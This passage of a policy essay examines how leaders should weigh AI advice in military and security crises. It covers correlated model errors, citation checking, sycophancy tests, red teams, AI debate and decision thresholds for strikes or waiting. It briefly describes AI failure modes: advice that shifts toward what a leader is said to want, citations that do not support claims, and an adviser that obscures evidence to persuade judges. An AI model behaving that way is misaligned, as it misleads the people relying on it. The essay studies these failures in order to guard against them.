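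Training probably helps, but a little training may be worse than none. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, the chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 19% for people with the least familiarity with AI, peaked at 29% for those in between, and fell to 22% for the most familiar. An introductory briefing might therefore make a wary minister more likely to change a decision after AI advice, though the survey compared different people and did not train anyone. The cadets' results are more encouraging, but their education lasts years and includes repeated practice at making decisions, so a minister should not expect the same benefit from a one-hour briefing.

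A single overall error rate can mislead people about how far to trust an AI. The missile-fuelling system in the earlier example was right in 98% of periods, yet about 96% of its warnings were false. An officer deciding whether to believe a warning should see the rate of false warnings. Even that figure may influence the officer less than experience with the system. Ventura and colleagues cite controlled studies in which the accuracy people observed while using a system often affected their reliance more than the accuracy they had read about.

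One experiment with 418 British adults tested whether warnings about an AI's limits help. Each participant saw 15 images of skin lesions, with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk and a score for the estimate's reliability. Beforehand, some participants saw that slightly rotating or blurring an image could greatly change the AI's answer. This warning had some effect on how closely their trust in individual predictions matched the AI's performance, but no reliable effect on their trust in the system as a whole. Seeing examples of confident or unconfident predictions made little difference.

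The set of images people saw seemed to matter much more. It explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust in individual predictions and the AI's performance, while the warnings and examples explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues infer that participants noticed how good the predictions were, but the gap would vary even if nobody noticed. If everyone's trust stayed at 70%, and the AI was right 50% of the time on one set and 75% on another, the gap would be 20 points on the first set and 5 on the second. Differences in the AI's accuracy alone may account for much of the result, because the choice of images explained only about 6% of the variation in trust itself.

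**Explanations** have mixed results. They removed the Israeli personnel's extra wariness of AI, which is an improvement only if the AI's information deserved as much trust as the human officers'. Ventura and colleagues cite other research in which explanations increased trust without reliably improving decisions. An explanation may also be persuasive without being the real reason for the AI's advice. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs encourage people to verify the AI's output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A list of the reports behind an assessment is therefore likely to be more useful to a minister than a page of fluent reasoning, because an aide can read the reports and check the assessment against them.

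Practice did not improve calibration in the skin-lesion experiment. Participants judged 15 predictions, but the researchers did not tell them the correct diagnoses, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Leaders are often in the same position when they receive assessments they cannot verify. Staff could give them better practice using old forecasts on questions that have since been settled. A minister would read each forecast, decide how far to rely on it, and then learn what happened. The set should include some confident forecasts that proved wrong and some surprising ones that proved right, so that the minister could not score well by trusting or doubting them all.

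## Checking advice before the outcome is known

Ministers can learn when to doubt an AI by practising on forecasts whose outcomes are known, but a new assessment has no known outcome to compare it with. Staff can still consult a second adviser, trace the AI's claims to their sources, vary the question to see whether the answer changes, or ask someone to argue the opposite case. Each check can catch only some errors, so passing it is reassuring only about those.

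### A second warning

Suppose a second AI system watches the same missile bases as the fuelling system in the earlier example and has the same error rates. The first system's warning raised the chance of an attack to 4.3%, which is odds of about 0.045 to 1. If the two systems err independently, a warning from the second multiplies those odds by 45 (its 90% detection rate divided by its 2% false-alarm rate):

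odds = 0.045 × 45 ≈ 2 to 1, or about 67%

If the second system repeats all of the first one's errors, its warning adds no evidence and the chance stays at 4.3%. Two systems that analyse the same satellite images may share nearly all their errors, because a drill that triggers a false warning from one will often trigger a false warning from the other.

The correlation between two advisers' errors, r, is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Most pairs fall somewhere in between. When the first adviser gives a false alarm, the chance that the second does too is 2% + (98% × r). The table assumes the same correlation for missed attacks.

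| Correlation of errors (r) | Chance of an attack after both systems warn |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 26% |
| 0.3 | 12% |
| 0.6 | 7% |
| 1 | 4.3% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes most of the second warning's value, because it raises the chance that the second system repeats a false alarm from 2% to about 12%. An agency would also struggle to show that the correlation is low. The first system gives about one false alarm a year, so after ten years staff would have about ten to examine. Even if the second system had repeated none of them, its true repeat rate could plausibly be as high as one in four. At that rate, two warnings would mean only about a 14% chance of an attack.

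With more than two advisers, a standard formula gives the effective number of independent ones:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of advisers and r is the average correlation between their errors. Five models with a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.5 independent advisers, and adding more models at that correlation would never raise the figure above 1.7. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) describes a similar real case, in which five models sorted software packages with a correlation of about 0.52 and so were together worth roughly 1.6 independent evaluations.

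### How often language models share errors

*Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) proposes that AI advice should reach a commander only if several independently developed systems agree on it. If the systems disagreed, a human would review the advice. Hill, of the US Army War College, and Blair, of Army Cyber Command, compare this to artillery, where a mission goes ahead only if separately calculated firing solutions match. The comparison fails if the systems make the same mistakes, as language models often do.

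*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

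Newer models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well models pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. In the wider group of leading models, those from different companies shared errors about as much as those from the same company. A government that buys from three suppliers may therefore get far fewer than three independent opinions.

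Unanimous agreement among AI models can also mislead. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be defensible readings, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

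Pairwise correlations can also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems, about two and a half times as many as the pairwise correlations predicted. The true ratio is uncertain because 17 is a small number, but leaders care most about this kind of failure, in which no adviser dissents.

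There is less evidence about forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions. This correlation probably overstates the problem. Spiro calculates each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an event that nobody could have foreseen counts as a shared error.

Combining models can still help if staff choose them for their differences. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions. The best combination used four of the models. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate on its own, but it was the hardest to replace because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly interchangeable. The researchers work for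 a forecasting company and used a single tournament, but their result fits the theory.

A simple majority vote among models is less promising. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote didn't show which one.

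Checking an AI's advice against different evidence probably helps more than asking a different brand of model. In 1979 and 1980, American officers recognised false missile alarms because they could check separate sensors. A second chatbot reading the same display would have been a much weaker check. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that giving each AI forecaster its own share of the evidence prevents herding. Staff would then have to pool the evidence for a final estimate instead of averaging the forecasters' answers.

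### Tracing claims to their sources

Even when nobody can verify an AI's assessment as a whole, someone can often verify some of its claims the same day. If an AI concludes that a ship is carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, for example, staff can list the claims on which that conclusion depends, trace each one to its original source, and mark those that nobody can check.

| Claim | How staff could check it now |
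|---|---|
| The manifest lists a certain alloy | Read the manifest |
| The alloy is suitable for centrifuges | Ask an engineer |
| An intercepted call refers to this ship | Have a linguist listen to the recording again |
| The buyer wants the alloy for weapons | No direct check |

If each claim has a 90% chance of being true, given that the ones above it are true, there is a 66% chance that all four are true. Confirming the first three would raise this to 90%. If one proves false, the conclusion loses its support, though it could still be true for other reasons. The leader also learns that the remaining doubt is about the buyer's intention, which an engineer cannot settle.

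AI systems can cite a source for every claim, but a working link doesn't show that the source supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that search the web and write research reports. For the leading models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim only 39–77% of the time. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

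These figures may be too harsh, because another AI did the grading and the method counted a citation as covering all the uncited sentences before it in a passage. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a different test in which 78–94% of citations supported the claim. Even at 94%, a briefing with 50 citations would contain about three that do not support its claims.

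Staff with little time should first check the parts of the advice that combine several documents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined research systems in which several AI agents divide the work. The agents that summarised a single document made few mistakes. In one system, the agent that coordinated the others caused 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. Checking each summary against its document would therefore have missed most of that system's errors.

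Tracing should also reveal when several reports have one origin. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave models false claims about invented people. A small model called phi4 accepted 21% of the claims when it saw one news report and 90% when it saw three identical copies attributed to different outlets. A note explaining that the copies came from one source did not significantly change phi4's acceptance rate, but it reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 76% to zero. An agency should run this test on its own system before relying on warnings about shared sources.

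In the same study, software that compares wording linked 92% of lightly edited news articles to the originals, but none of the articles that an AI had reworded. Such software would probably also miss AI rewriting like that in the Chinese ship case. A permanent reference number attached to each claim would remain after the rewriting. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) recommends linking every key claim to specific evidence in this way and displaying contradictions instead of obscuring them.

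*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) estimates that about 16% of the sources cited by AI search engines were AI-generated, so tracing a claim to its source may lead only to more AI output. Even perfect citations show only who made a claim, not whether it is true. Curveball's reports of mobile laboratories were false, but every citation to them could have been accurate, because he really had told the Germans about the laboratories.

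### Changing the question to see whether the answer moves

Staff can also test the AI's answer by changing one thing at a time and asking again in a fresh conversation. For example, they might ask in some conversations for the chance that a rival will attack and in others for the chance that it will not. The two answers should add up to 100%, so if they are 70% and 45%, at least one is wrong.

Staff can test how much an assessment depends on a source by removing that source and asking the model again. If the estimate falls from 80% to 30%, they should check the source carefully before anyone acts. They should remove everything that came from the same origin, because deleting one of Curveball's hundred reports would have changed almost nothing. Staff should also try removing all the new intelligence. If the estimate is still 80%, the model may be relying on the rival's reputation.

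A third test checks for sycophancy. Staff give the model the same evidence three times, first without mentioning the leader's view, then saying that the leader hopes for one answer, and then saying that the leader hopes for the other. If the estimate shifts toward whichever answer the leader is said to want, staff should discard the versions that mention the leader's hopes.

All these tests need repeated runs. If a model's answers vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, single answers to two versions typically differ by about 28 points by chance alone. With 25 answers to each version, the averages typically differ by only about 6 points by chance, so a shift of more than about 11 points merits staff attention.

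Asking the model what its forecast depends on would be quicker but seems to work badly. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast 59 basketball games and 15 other events many times each. They then looked for factual questions that the runs disagreed on and that could have changed the forecast. When they asked models to name these questions in advance, the lists matched less well than a random shuffle would have. For example, a model predicted that its forecasts of whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt would depend on whether the airline would have enough cash. The forecasts instead differed over other matters, such as how much weight to give a rival airline's recent bankruptcy.

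Reading one forecast closely helped but still missed many of the questions, so Reber and colleagues recommend comparing many runs for high-stakes decisions. The models that wrote the forecasts were mostly small, and stronger ones may be better at assessing themselves. A more lasting weakness is that comparing runs reveals only the points on which they differ. If every run treats a captured document as genuine, the comparison will not reveal that it could be forged.

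An answer can therefore be consistent and still be wrong. When Kohli reworded the instructions or reversed the order of the possible labels, the nine models still shared errors to almost the same degree. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that a model's consistency on a medical topic did not predict where it made mistakes. These tests are good at exposing fragile advice, but leaders have only a little more reason to believe advice that passes them.

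### Red teams, devil's advocates and AI debate

A red team is a group that attacks a plan or assessment, often from the enemy's point of view. A devil's advocate is one person assigned to oppose the favoured conclusion. Both start from the existing assessment and its evidence, and they can expose an explanation that nobody had considered but cannot supply a fact that nobody has collected.

A red team's output is easy to misuse, and President Obama may have given too much weight to the red team's low probability estimate in the Abbottabad debate. People who must argue one side are not reporting the probability they believe, so staff should treat their arguments as a list of things to check and leave their estimate out of the average.

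AI can play this part cheaply, and one experiment is encouraging. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three chose a job candidate, with each member holding some information that the others lacked. Without help, 32.6% of groups agreed on the best candidate. This rose to 56.5% when an AI that did not know the right answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate. The experiment did not test the devil's advocacy separately, so the improvement may have come mostly from getting quiet members to share what they knew.

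Other results are weaker. Participants in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) said an AI devil's advocate had a subtle effect on decisions, and some junior members doubted that it was worth the mental effort. One said it made them feel less alone in disagreeing, which could matter when a president has already praised the AI. Telling a model to challenge itself seems to do little. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) found no significant improvement from asking a model to weigh "yes" against "no" in several steps, or to imagine how events might unfold and how its forecast might fail.

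In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare this with a single AI adviser, which they assign to argue for the wrong answer about half the time. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested both on people judging claims about COVID-19. Debate raised the share of correct judgements from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, the share fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

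| Judge's first answer | Single adviser's position | Judges right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90% |
| Right | Wrong | 49% |
| Wrong | Right | 75% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 19% |

The second row should worry a leader most, because a wrong adviser persuaded about half of the judges to abandon a correct answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that an earlier study found many such errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

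The table also shows when debate is useful. If the adviser had been right 90% of the time and just as persuasive, about 79% of judges would have ended up right, more than with debate. Debate gives the wrong side equal time, so on these figures it helps only if the adviser is right less than about 70% of the time. A leader with a well-tested adviser on a routine question may not need a debate, but one facing an unprecedented question usually can't know whether the adviser is right that often.

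*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that debate helps people judge questions on little-known scientific topics. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser brought no improvement. Each question had only two possible answers, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be chance. An agency should not assume that a cheap model can judge a debate for busy staff.

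*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation for these mixed results. On coding and logic tasks, debate helped an AI judge only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Otherwise it had no effect. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, which makes the method more practical when time is short. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format that may suit weak judges better, in which two AI advisers settle their differences step by step. It beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest AI judges but did slightly worse with stronger ones.

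Discussion among AI advisers can also remove disagreement that might reveal a mistake. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), models debated whether computer code was correct. By the third round, every wrong decision was unanimous, so looking for dissent could not have exposed any of them. Discussion can also help. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025), accuracy improved by about 4% when three different models read one another's forecasts and revised their own, but three copies of one model gained nothing. A sensible approach is to record each system's answer before the discussion, then show the leader both the first and final answers.

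### Where checks stop and false assurance begins

Checking cannot settle some questions. If a rival leader has not yet decided whether to attack, there is no secret order to find. An enemy can make several channels agree by planting the same deception in each, and staff cannot trace evidence that no one has collected. They also cannot check how an enemy will respond to a strike until it has happened, when the decision can no longer be reversed.

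A series of checks can make a leader more confident than it should. Suppose a minister thinks an assessment is 70% likely to be right, and staff run three checks, each of which passes 95% of right assessments and 60% of wrong ones. The assessment passes all three. If the checks are independent, the minister should now be about 90% sure. If they miss the same errors and always give the same result, the minister should be only about 79% sure. Three language models checking a fourth may be closer to the second case.

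Staff can also weaken a check by repeating it until the assessment passes. If an aide rewords the prompt after each failure, a wrong assessment has a 94% chance of passing within three independent attempts. A pass should then raise the minister's confidence in the assessment only from 70% to 71%, but a briefing that mentions only the final pass will look as reassuring as one in which the assessment passed the first time.

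## When advice is strong enough to act on

After staff have finished checking, the leader may still have only an estimate, such as a 67% chance of an attack. Whether that is high enough depends on the action the leader is considering, since it is ample reason to call a minister back from holiday but a poor reason to start a war.

### The decision threshold

Doctors face a simpler version of this problem. *How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a patient with a sore throat who may have a streptococcal infection. Antibiotics help if the patient has the infection and can do needless harm if not, so the doctor should prescribe them only if the infection is likely enough. *The threshold model revisited* sets out a method, developed by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, for finding that threshold, which is the probability at which treating and not treating are equally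 good.

The same method works for threats. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, F the loss from acting when the threat is absent, and M the loss from not acting when it is real. Both losses are measured from what the leader would have lost by choosing correctly. Then:

Expected loss from acting = (1 − p) × F

Expected loss from not acting = p × M

Acting is better if (1 − p) × F is smaller than p × M, which is the same as:

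p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes it as the link between evidence, which comes in degrees, and a decision, which is yes or no. Only the ratio of F to M matters, so a leader needs to judge how many times worse one mistake would be than the other, but does not have to put a number on the harm of a war.

M is easy to overstate because it includes only the harm that acting would have prevented. If enemy missiles are already in flight, retaliating will not save the cities they are about to hit, so M excludes the destruction of those cities.

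### Striking, mobilising and dispersing

In the earlier example, the chance of an attack was 4.3% after one warning of missile fuelling and 67% after a second, fully independent warning. The table shows which responses each figure would justify. The losses are invented, and only their ratio within each row matters.

| Response | F | M | Threshold | Enough at 4.3%? | Enough at 67%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
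| Strike the missile bases | 9 | 1 | 90% | No | No |
| Mobilise the army | 1 | 9 | 10% | No | Yes |
| Disperse forces so that one attack cannot destroy them | 1 | 99 | 1% | Yes | Yes |

Even when an attack is 67% likely, striking has an expected loss of about 3, more than four times the 0.67 expected from waiting. To justify striking, a leader would have to think a mistaken strike was at most about twice as bad as a mistaken wait. When an attack is only 4.3% likely, dispersing is right even though the warning is probably false. Deciding whether to believe the warning is therefore not enough, because the three decisions need different answers.

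Before comparing an AI's probability with the threshold, staff should correct it for the system's record and for possible mistakes in the analysis. The corrected probability may not be able to reach a very high threshold. Suppose a mistaken strike would be 99 times as bad as a mistaken wait, which makes the threshold 99%, and the AI estimates a 99.9% chance of an attack. If there is a 2% chance that its analysis is unsound, and the chance of an attack in that case is 50%, the overall probability is 98.9%, which is below the threshold.

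Dispersing forces could provoke a war even though the leader can call them back, because the rival may see bombers leaving their bases and conclude that an attack is coming. Suppose the harm from a war is 100, and dispersing raises the chance of war by five percentage points when the rival had planned nothing. F then rises from 1 to 6 and the threshold from 1% to 5.7%, so a 4.3% chance of attack no longer justifies dispersing. Staff should therefore look first for precautions that the rival won't notice or won't mind, such as cancelling leave or pointing another satellite at the bases.

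### The value of waiting

The formula compares acting with not acting, but a leader can often decide later, after learning more. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) studies this choice for wild land that cannot be restored once it is built on. If people may later learn how much the land is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value because it keeps both choices open. Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year. Economists call this extra value quasi-option value, and the OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the act is irreversible and there is a chance to learn.

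Suppose a government thinks there is an 80% chance that a foreign factory is making nuclear warheads and a 20% chance that it makes fertiliser. An agent will find out which within a week. Waiting a week to strike would achieve less because the factory would have shipped some of the warheads by then.

| Choice | Value if it makes warheads | Value if it makes fertiliser | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
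| Strike now | 100 | −300 | 20 |
| Never strike | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait a week, then strike only if the agent confirms the warheads | 80 | 0 | 64 |

Here F is 300 and M is 100, so the threshold is 75%. An 80% chance exceeds it, so striking now has a higher expected value than never striking. But waiting is worth more than three times as much as striking now. The delay lowers the expected value by 16, while avoiding a mistaken strike raises it by 60. The chance to learn raises the probability needed to justify striking today from 75% to about 94%.

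Waiting can be the better choice even if the agent might fail. If the agent had a 50% chance of exposing an innocent factory as innocent within the week, waiting would be worth 34. It would beat an immediate strike as long as that chance was above about 27%. But if nothing would be learned during the week, waiting would only reduce the value of a strike from 20 to 4. A minister who proposes to wait should therefore be able to say what evidence might arrive, and when.

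Companies face a similar choice before they build a factory. According to *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), they usually cannot recover the money but can often wait for news about prices and costs. However, a foreign government may use the delay to move the warheads or plant false evidence, whereas a competitor does not normally use it to hide the information a company is waiting for.

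The argument for waiting is also weaker when the leader has to act to learn more. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever the developer did. More surveillance of the Chinese ship might have helped, but boarding it was the surest way to learn what it was carrying. When waiting reveals little, a leader needs a smaller step that provides more information, such as asking a friendly port to inspect the ship.

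The rule is most reliable when the choice is between acting fully and not acting at all. When a leader can choose how far to go, such as how many troops to send, a chance to learn is not always a reason to commit less. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the argument for staying flexible holds in more cases than economists had recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to accept a worse present for a better future.

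### When waiting cannot be undone

Waiting may also remove options. Suppose an AI system detects a cluster of unusual illnesses in a city and estimates a 20% chance of a dangerous epidemic. Closing the airport causes a loss of 10. If the epidemic is real, closing the airport today prevents a loss of 200, but closing it in two weeks prevents a loss of only 50, because the disease will have spread. Acting now has an expected value of 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30. Waiting two weeks for confirmation has an expected value of 0.2 × (50 − 10) = 8. The government should close the airport now, even though the closure will probably prove unnecessary.

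This result follows from Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, which favours keeping options open. That can require action, such as closing an airport, because the government can reopen it later but can't reverse the spread of a virus.

A president who launches in response to a false warning starts a nuclear war, but waiting when the warning is real may mean losing missiles that sit in known silos. The loss from waiting (M) depends mostly on which weapons would survive an attack. If submarines at sea could still retaliate, M would be small compared with the harm from a false launch (F), and the probability of a real attack needed to justify launching would be close to 100%. If nothing would survive, M would be larger, and so would the pressure to launch on a doubtful warning.

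Horowitz (2026) predicts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the more confident governments are that their forces could retaliate after an attack, the less likely they are to use AI in dangerous ways to gain speed. He thinks automation might tempt North Korea or Pakistan more than the United States. If this is right, a leader who wants to be able to doubt a warning may gain more from submarines that are hard to find than from a more accurate warning system.

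The Soviet Union tried another way to make waiting safer. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) describes Perimeter, a system reportedly built in the 1980s. If its sensors detected a nuclear attack and senior commanders stayed silent for a set time, it would give launch authority to a fairly junior officer. In theory, Soviet leaders could take longer to decide because they knew that retaliation would follow even if they died. But the system also added a new way to start a war by accident, because a sensor fault combined with a communications failure could have put the decision in that officer's hands when no attack had happened.

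### Whether AI gives leaders more time

Leaders once had much longer to consider a nuclear warning. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* notes that in the early Cold War a president could expect an hour or more of warning before bombers arrived, and the attacker could still recall them. An intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour, and nobody can recall it.

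Suppose staff need 8 of those 30 minutes to detect and confirm an attack, and the forces need 10 to receive and carry out an order. That leaves the president 12 minutes to think. AI that cut detection and confirmation to 3 minutes would give the president 17. If it also produced ten new reports that each took a minute to read, the president would have only 7. Even instant detection and confirmation would add only 8 minutes, because the missile would still arrive in 30.

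AI could give leaders more time by detecting launches faster and filtering out false alarms better. Horowitz argues that recognising a launch sooner could leave time for deliberation, and Chatham House adds that leaders could use the extra time to calm a crisis. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to remove false missile tracks by examining an object's speed, shape and altitude. If staff dismiss a false alarm at this stage, it takes none of the president's time. But staff have to believe the AI when it reports a false alarm, and Horowitz warns that this benefit could be lost if people distrust a good system.

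Writing for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Slovic and Lin (2026) suggest in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that such systems could overwhelm leaders because warnings, images and interpretations can now arrive faster than people can absorb them. Accuracy does not solve this problem. In one of their examples, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, but a worried official reads the movement as possible preparation for an attack. The Irregular Warfare Center argues that engineers are designing military AI specifically to shorten the interval between detection and decision. That claim conflates the time it takes to detect a threat with the time a leader has to decide. Detecting a threat sooner gives a leader more time, unless commanders use the minutes saved to act sooner.

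Armed forces buy AI partly to act faster than their opponents. Horowitz describes how this speed could affect nuclear decisions even if AI is kept out of nuclear weapons systems. A government that fears losing a conventional war within hours may plan to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, or may authorise commanders in advance to fire. People under such pressure also rely more on snap judgements. Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence yet to show whether AI will raise or lower the risk of nuclear war.

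Scharre and Depp reported that nuclear operations are a lower priority for the Pentagon's AI work. AI will therefore probably speed up conventional wars, and may reduce the time leaders have to decide, before better missile warning gives a president any extra minutes.

AI could give leaders far more time to decide by warning them before a launch. A warning from the fuelling system might come days ahead, but with only a 4.3% chance that an attack is coming. That chance is too low to justify a strike but high enough to justify quietly dispersing forces or telephoning the rival. The evidence may be much stronger after a launch, but those less drastic steps may no longer be possible.

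### When nobody trusts the probability

All these calculations need a value for p, and a leader may doubt that anyone has a reliable one. Suppose AI systems and analysts put the chance of an invasion at between 2% and 14%, and nobody can tell which estimate is best supported. Mobilising the army would mean a loss of 5 and would stop an invasion. An invasion of an unprepared country would mean a loss of 50. F is therefore 5, M is 45, and the threshold is 10%, which is within the range of estimates.

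| Rule | Loss from mobilising | Loss from waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, using the middle estimate of 8% | 5 | 4 | Wait |
| Ambiguity-averse: judge each option by the estimate that makes it look worst | 5 | 7 (at 14%) | Mobilise |
| Worst case: ignore probabilities and compare the worst outcomes | 5 | 50 | Mobilise |

The worst-case rule is attractive when a leader has no idea how likely a disaster is, but it ignores evidence about likelihood. It leads to the same choice whether the chance of invasion is 14% or one in a billion. In the fuelling example, forces following the rule would disperse every week. Real preparations occur in about 1 week in 1,000, so the country would incur losses of about 1,000 to prevent a single loss of 99. The rule also can't help a leader choose between striking and waiting if both could end in nuclear war, because their worst outcomes are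 then the same. An AI can also easily describe an even worse outcome for whichever option its user dislikes.

Evidence can still change the decision under the ambiguity-averse rule. If new intelligence lowered the highest estimate below 10%, the leader would wait. The rule does not always favour action, because it penalises whichever option depends more on the doubtful probability. Mobilising brings a loss of 5 whether or not an attack comes, but a first strike is a catastrophe if no attack was coming, so the rule will often count against a strike.

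Its weakness is that one extreme estimate can decide the outcome. An official who wants to mobilise needs to find only one AI system that gives an estimate of 14%. Consulting more systems can widen the range but can't narrow it, so a leader who asks for more opinions becomes more likely to mobilise even if most of the estimates are reassuring. Staff can limit this by counting only estimates from sources with a good record on similar questions, but for a new kind of crisis no such sources may exist.

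Friedman and Zeckhauser would combine the estimates into one number, weighted by how believable each is. This is usually best for reversible decisions, but the leader should first check whether the disagreement affects the decision. If estimates range from 2% to 14%, they all justify dispersing, which has a threshold of 1%, and rule out striking, which has a threshold of 90%. They disagree only about mobilising, so better intelligence would help there. For an irreversible act, a leader could reasonably demand that even the lowest credible estimate exceed the threshold. This protects against poorly founded numbers, but it would be a mistake in an epidemic, where waiting does the permanent damage.

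### Who decides how bad a mistake would be

How much worse a mistaken strike is than a mistaken wait depends on how much weight someone gives to foreign civilians, the country's own soldiers and people not yet born. A forecasting record cannot show whether it is nine times as bad or ninety. Medical researchers often keep such judgements separate from the forecast. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, for example, uses a prediction model to estimate the probability of disease, but values the possible outcomes according to the decision-maker's preferences. Governments have another reason to keep the two separate, because voters can hold a president, but not a chatbot, responsible for those values.

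An AI's recommendation to act depends on a value judgement about how bad each possible mistake would be, which the AI usually doesn't state. Suppose it estimates a 70% chance that a ship carries weapons and advises interception. That advice makes sense only if a mistaken interception is less than about 2.3 times as bad as letting the weapons through. A president who thinks it would be ten times as bad should accept the estimate but reject the advice, because interception would then be justified only if the chance of weapons were above about 91%.

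Developers' values can also distort the probability an AI reports. If developers who dread a missed attack build a system that reports 30% when the evidence supports 4.3%, a leader who shares that fear and has already lowered the threshold for mobilising to 10% will mobilise when the evidence doesn't justify it. Wording can have a similar effect. Depp and Scharre give the example of an AI trained to detect when missiles are taking on fuel. If it reports "fueling", an analyst may look for more information, but "preparing to launch" is a conclusion that the evidence may not support.

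The division is imperfect because the size of F is partly a matter of fact. Forecasters, including AI, can estimate how many people a mistaken strike would kill and how likely the rival would be to retaliate, but the leader must decide how much each outcome matters.

Leaders may be bad at weighing large numbers of deaths. Slovic and Lin describe an experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city would end sooner, saving American troops. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% of participants preferred it to continuing the war, and 27.6% still did when it would kill 2 million. Support fell by only four points although the number of deaths rose 20-fold, an effect they call psychic numbing.

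When participants later saw both strikes together, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%. But support for using some nuclear weapon rose to 40%, mostly because the smaller strike now looked moderate. An AI that drafts a president's list of options could therefore change the decision by adding one that nobody is likely to choose, even if every probability it gives is accurate. The participants were members of the public who knew nobody would die, so presidents may respond differently.

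*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), the study behind these figures, also found that opponents of nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as projected American troop deaths rose. Because the loss from not striking had grown, that change is easier to defend than treating 2 million deaths as hardly worse than 100,000.

Fear of blame can also shift the threshold. *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions* describes a theory in which people suffer both from a bad outcome and from comparing it with the choice they gave up. If a president's dread of being blamed for an invasion doubles M in the mobilisation example, the threshold falls from 10% to 5.3%, and the middle estimate of 8% is then enough to act on. Regret theory may describe how leaders decide, but a leader's own regret should count for very little because citizens would bear most of the losses from an invasion.

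One protection is to set the ratio of F to M before a crisis, with the non-nuclear options listed alongside it. A president can't foresee every situation and should be free to change the ratio. But a president who set the threshold for a strike at 90% in January and wants to strike at 67% in June would have to explain to advisers what had changed.

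## A standard for AI advisory outputs

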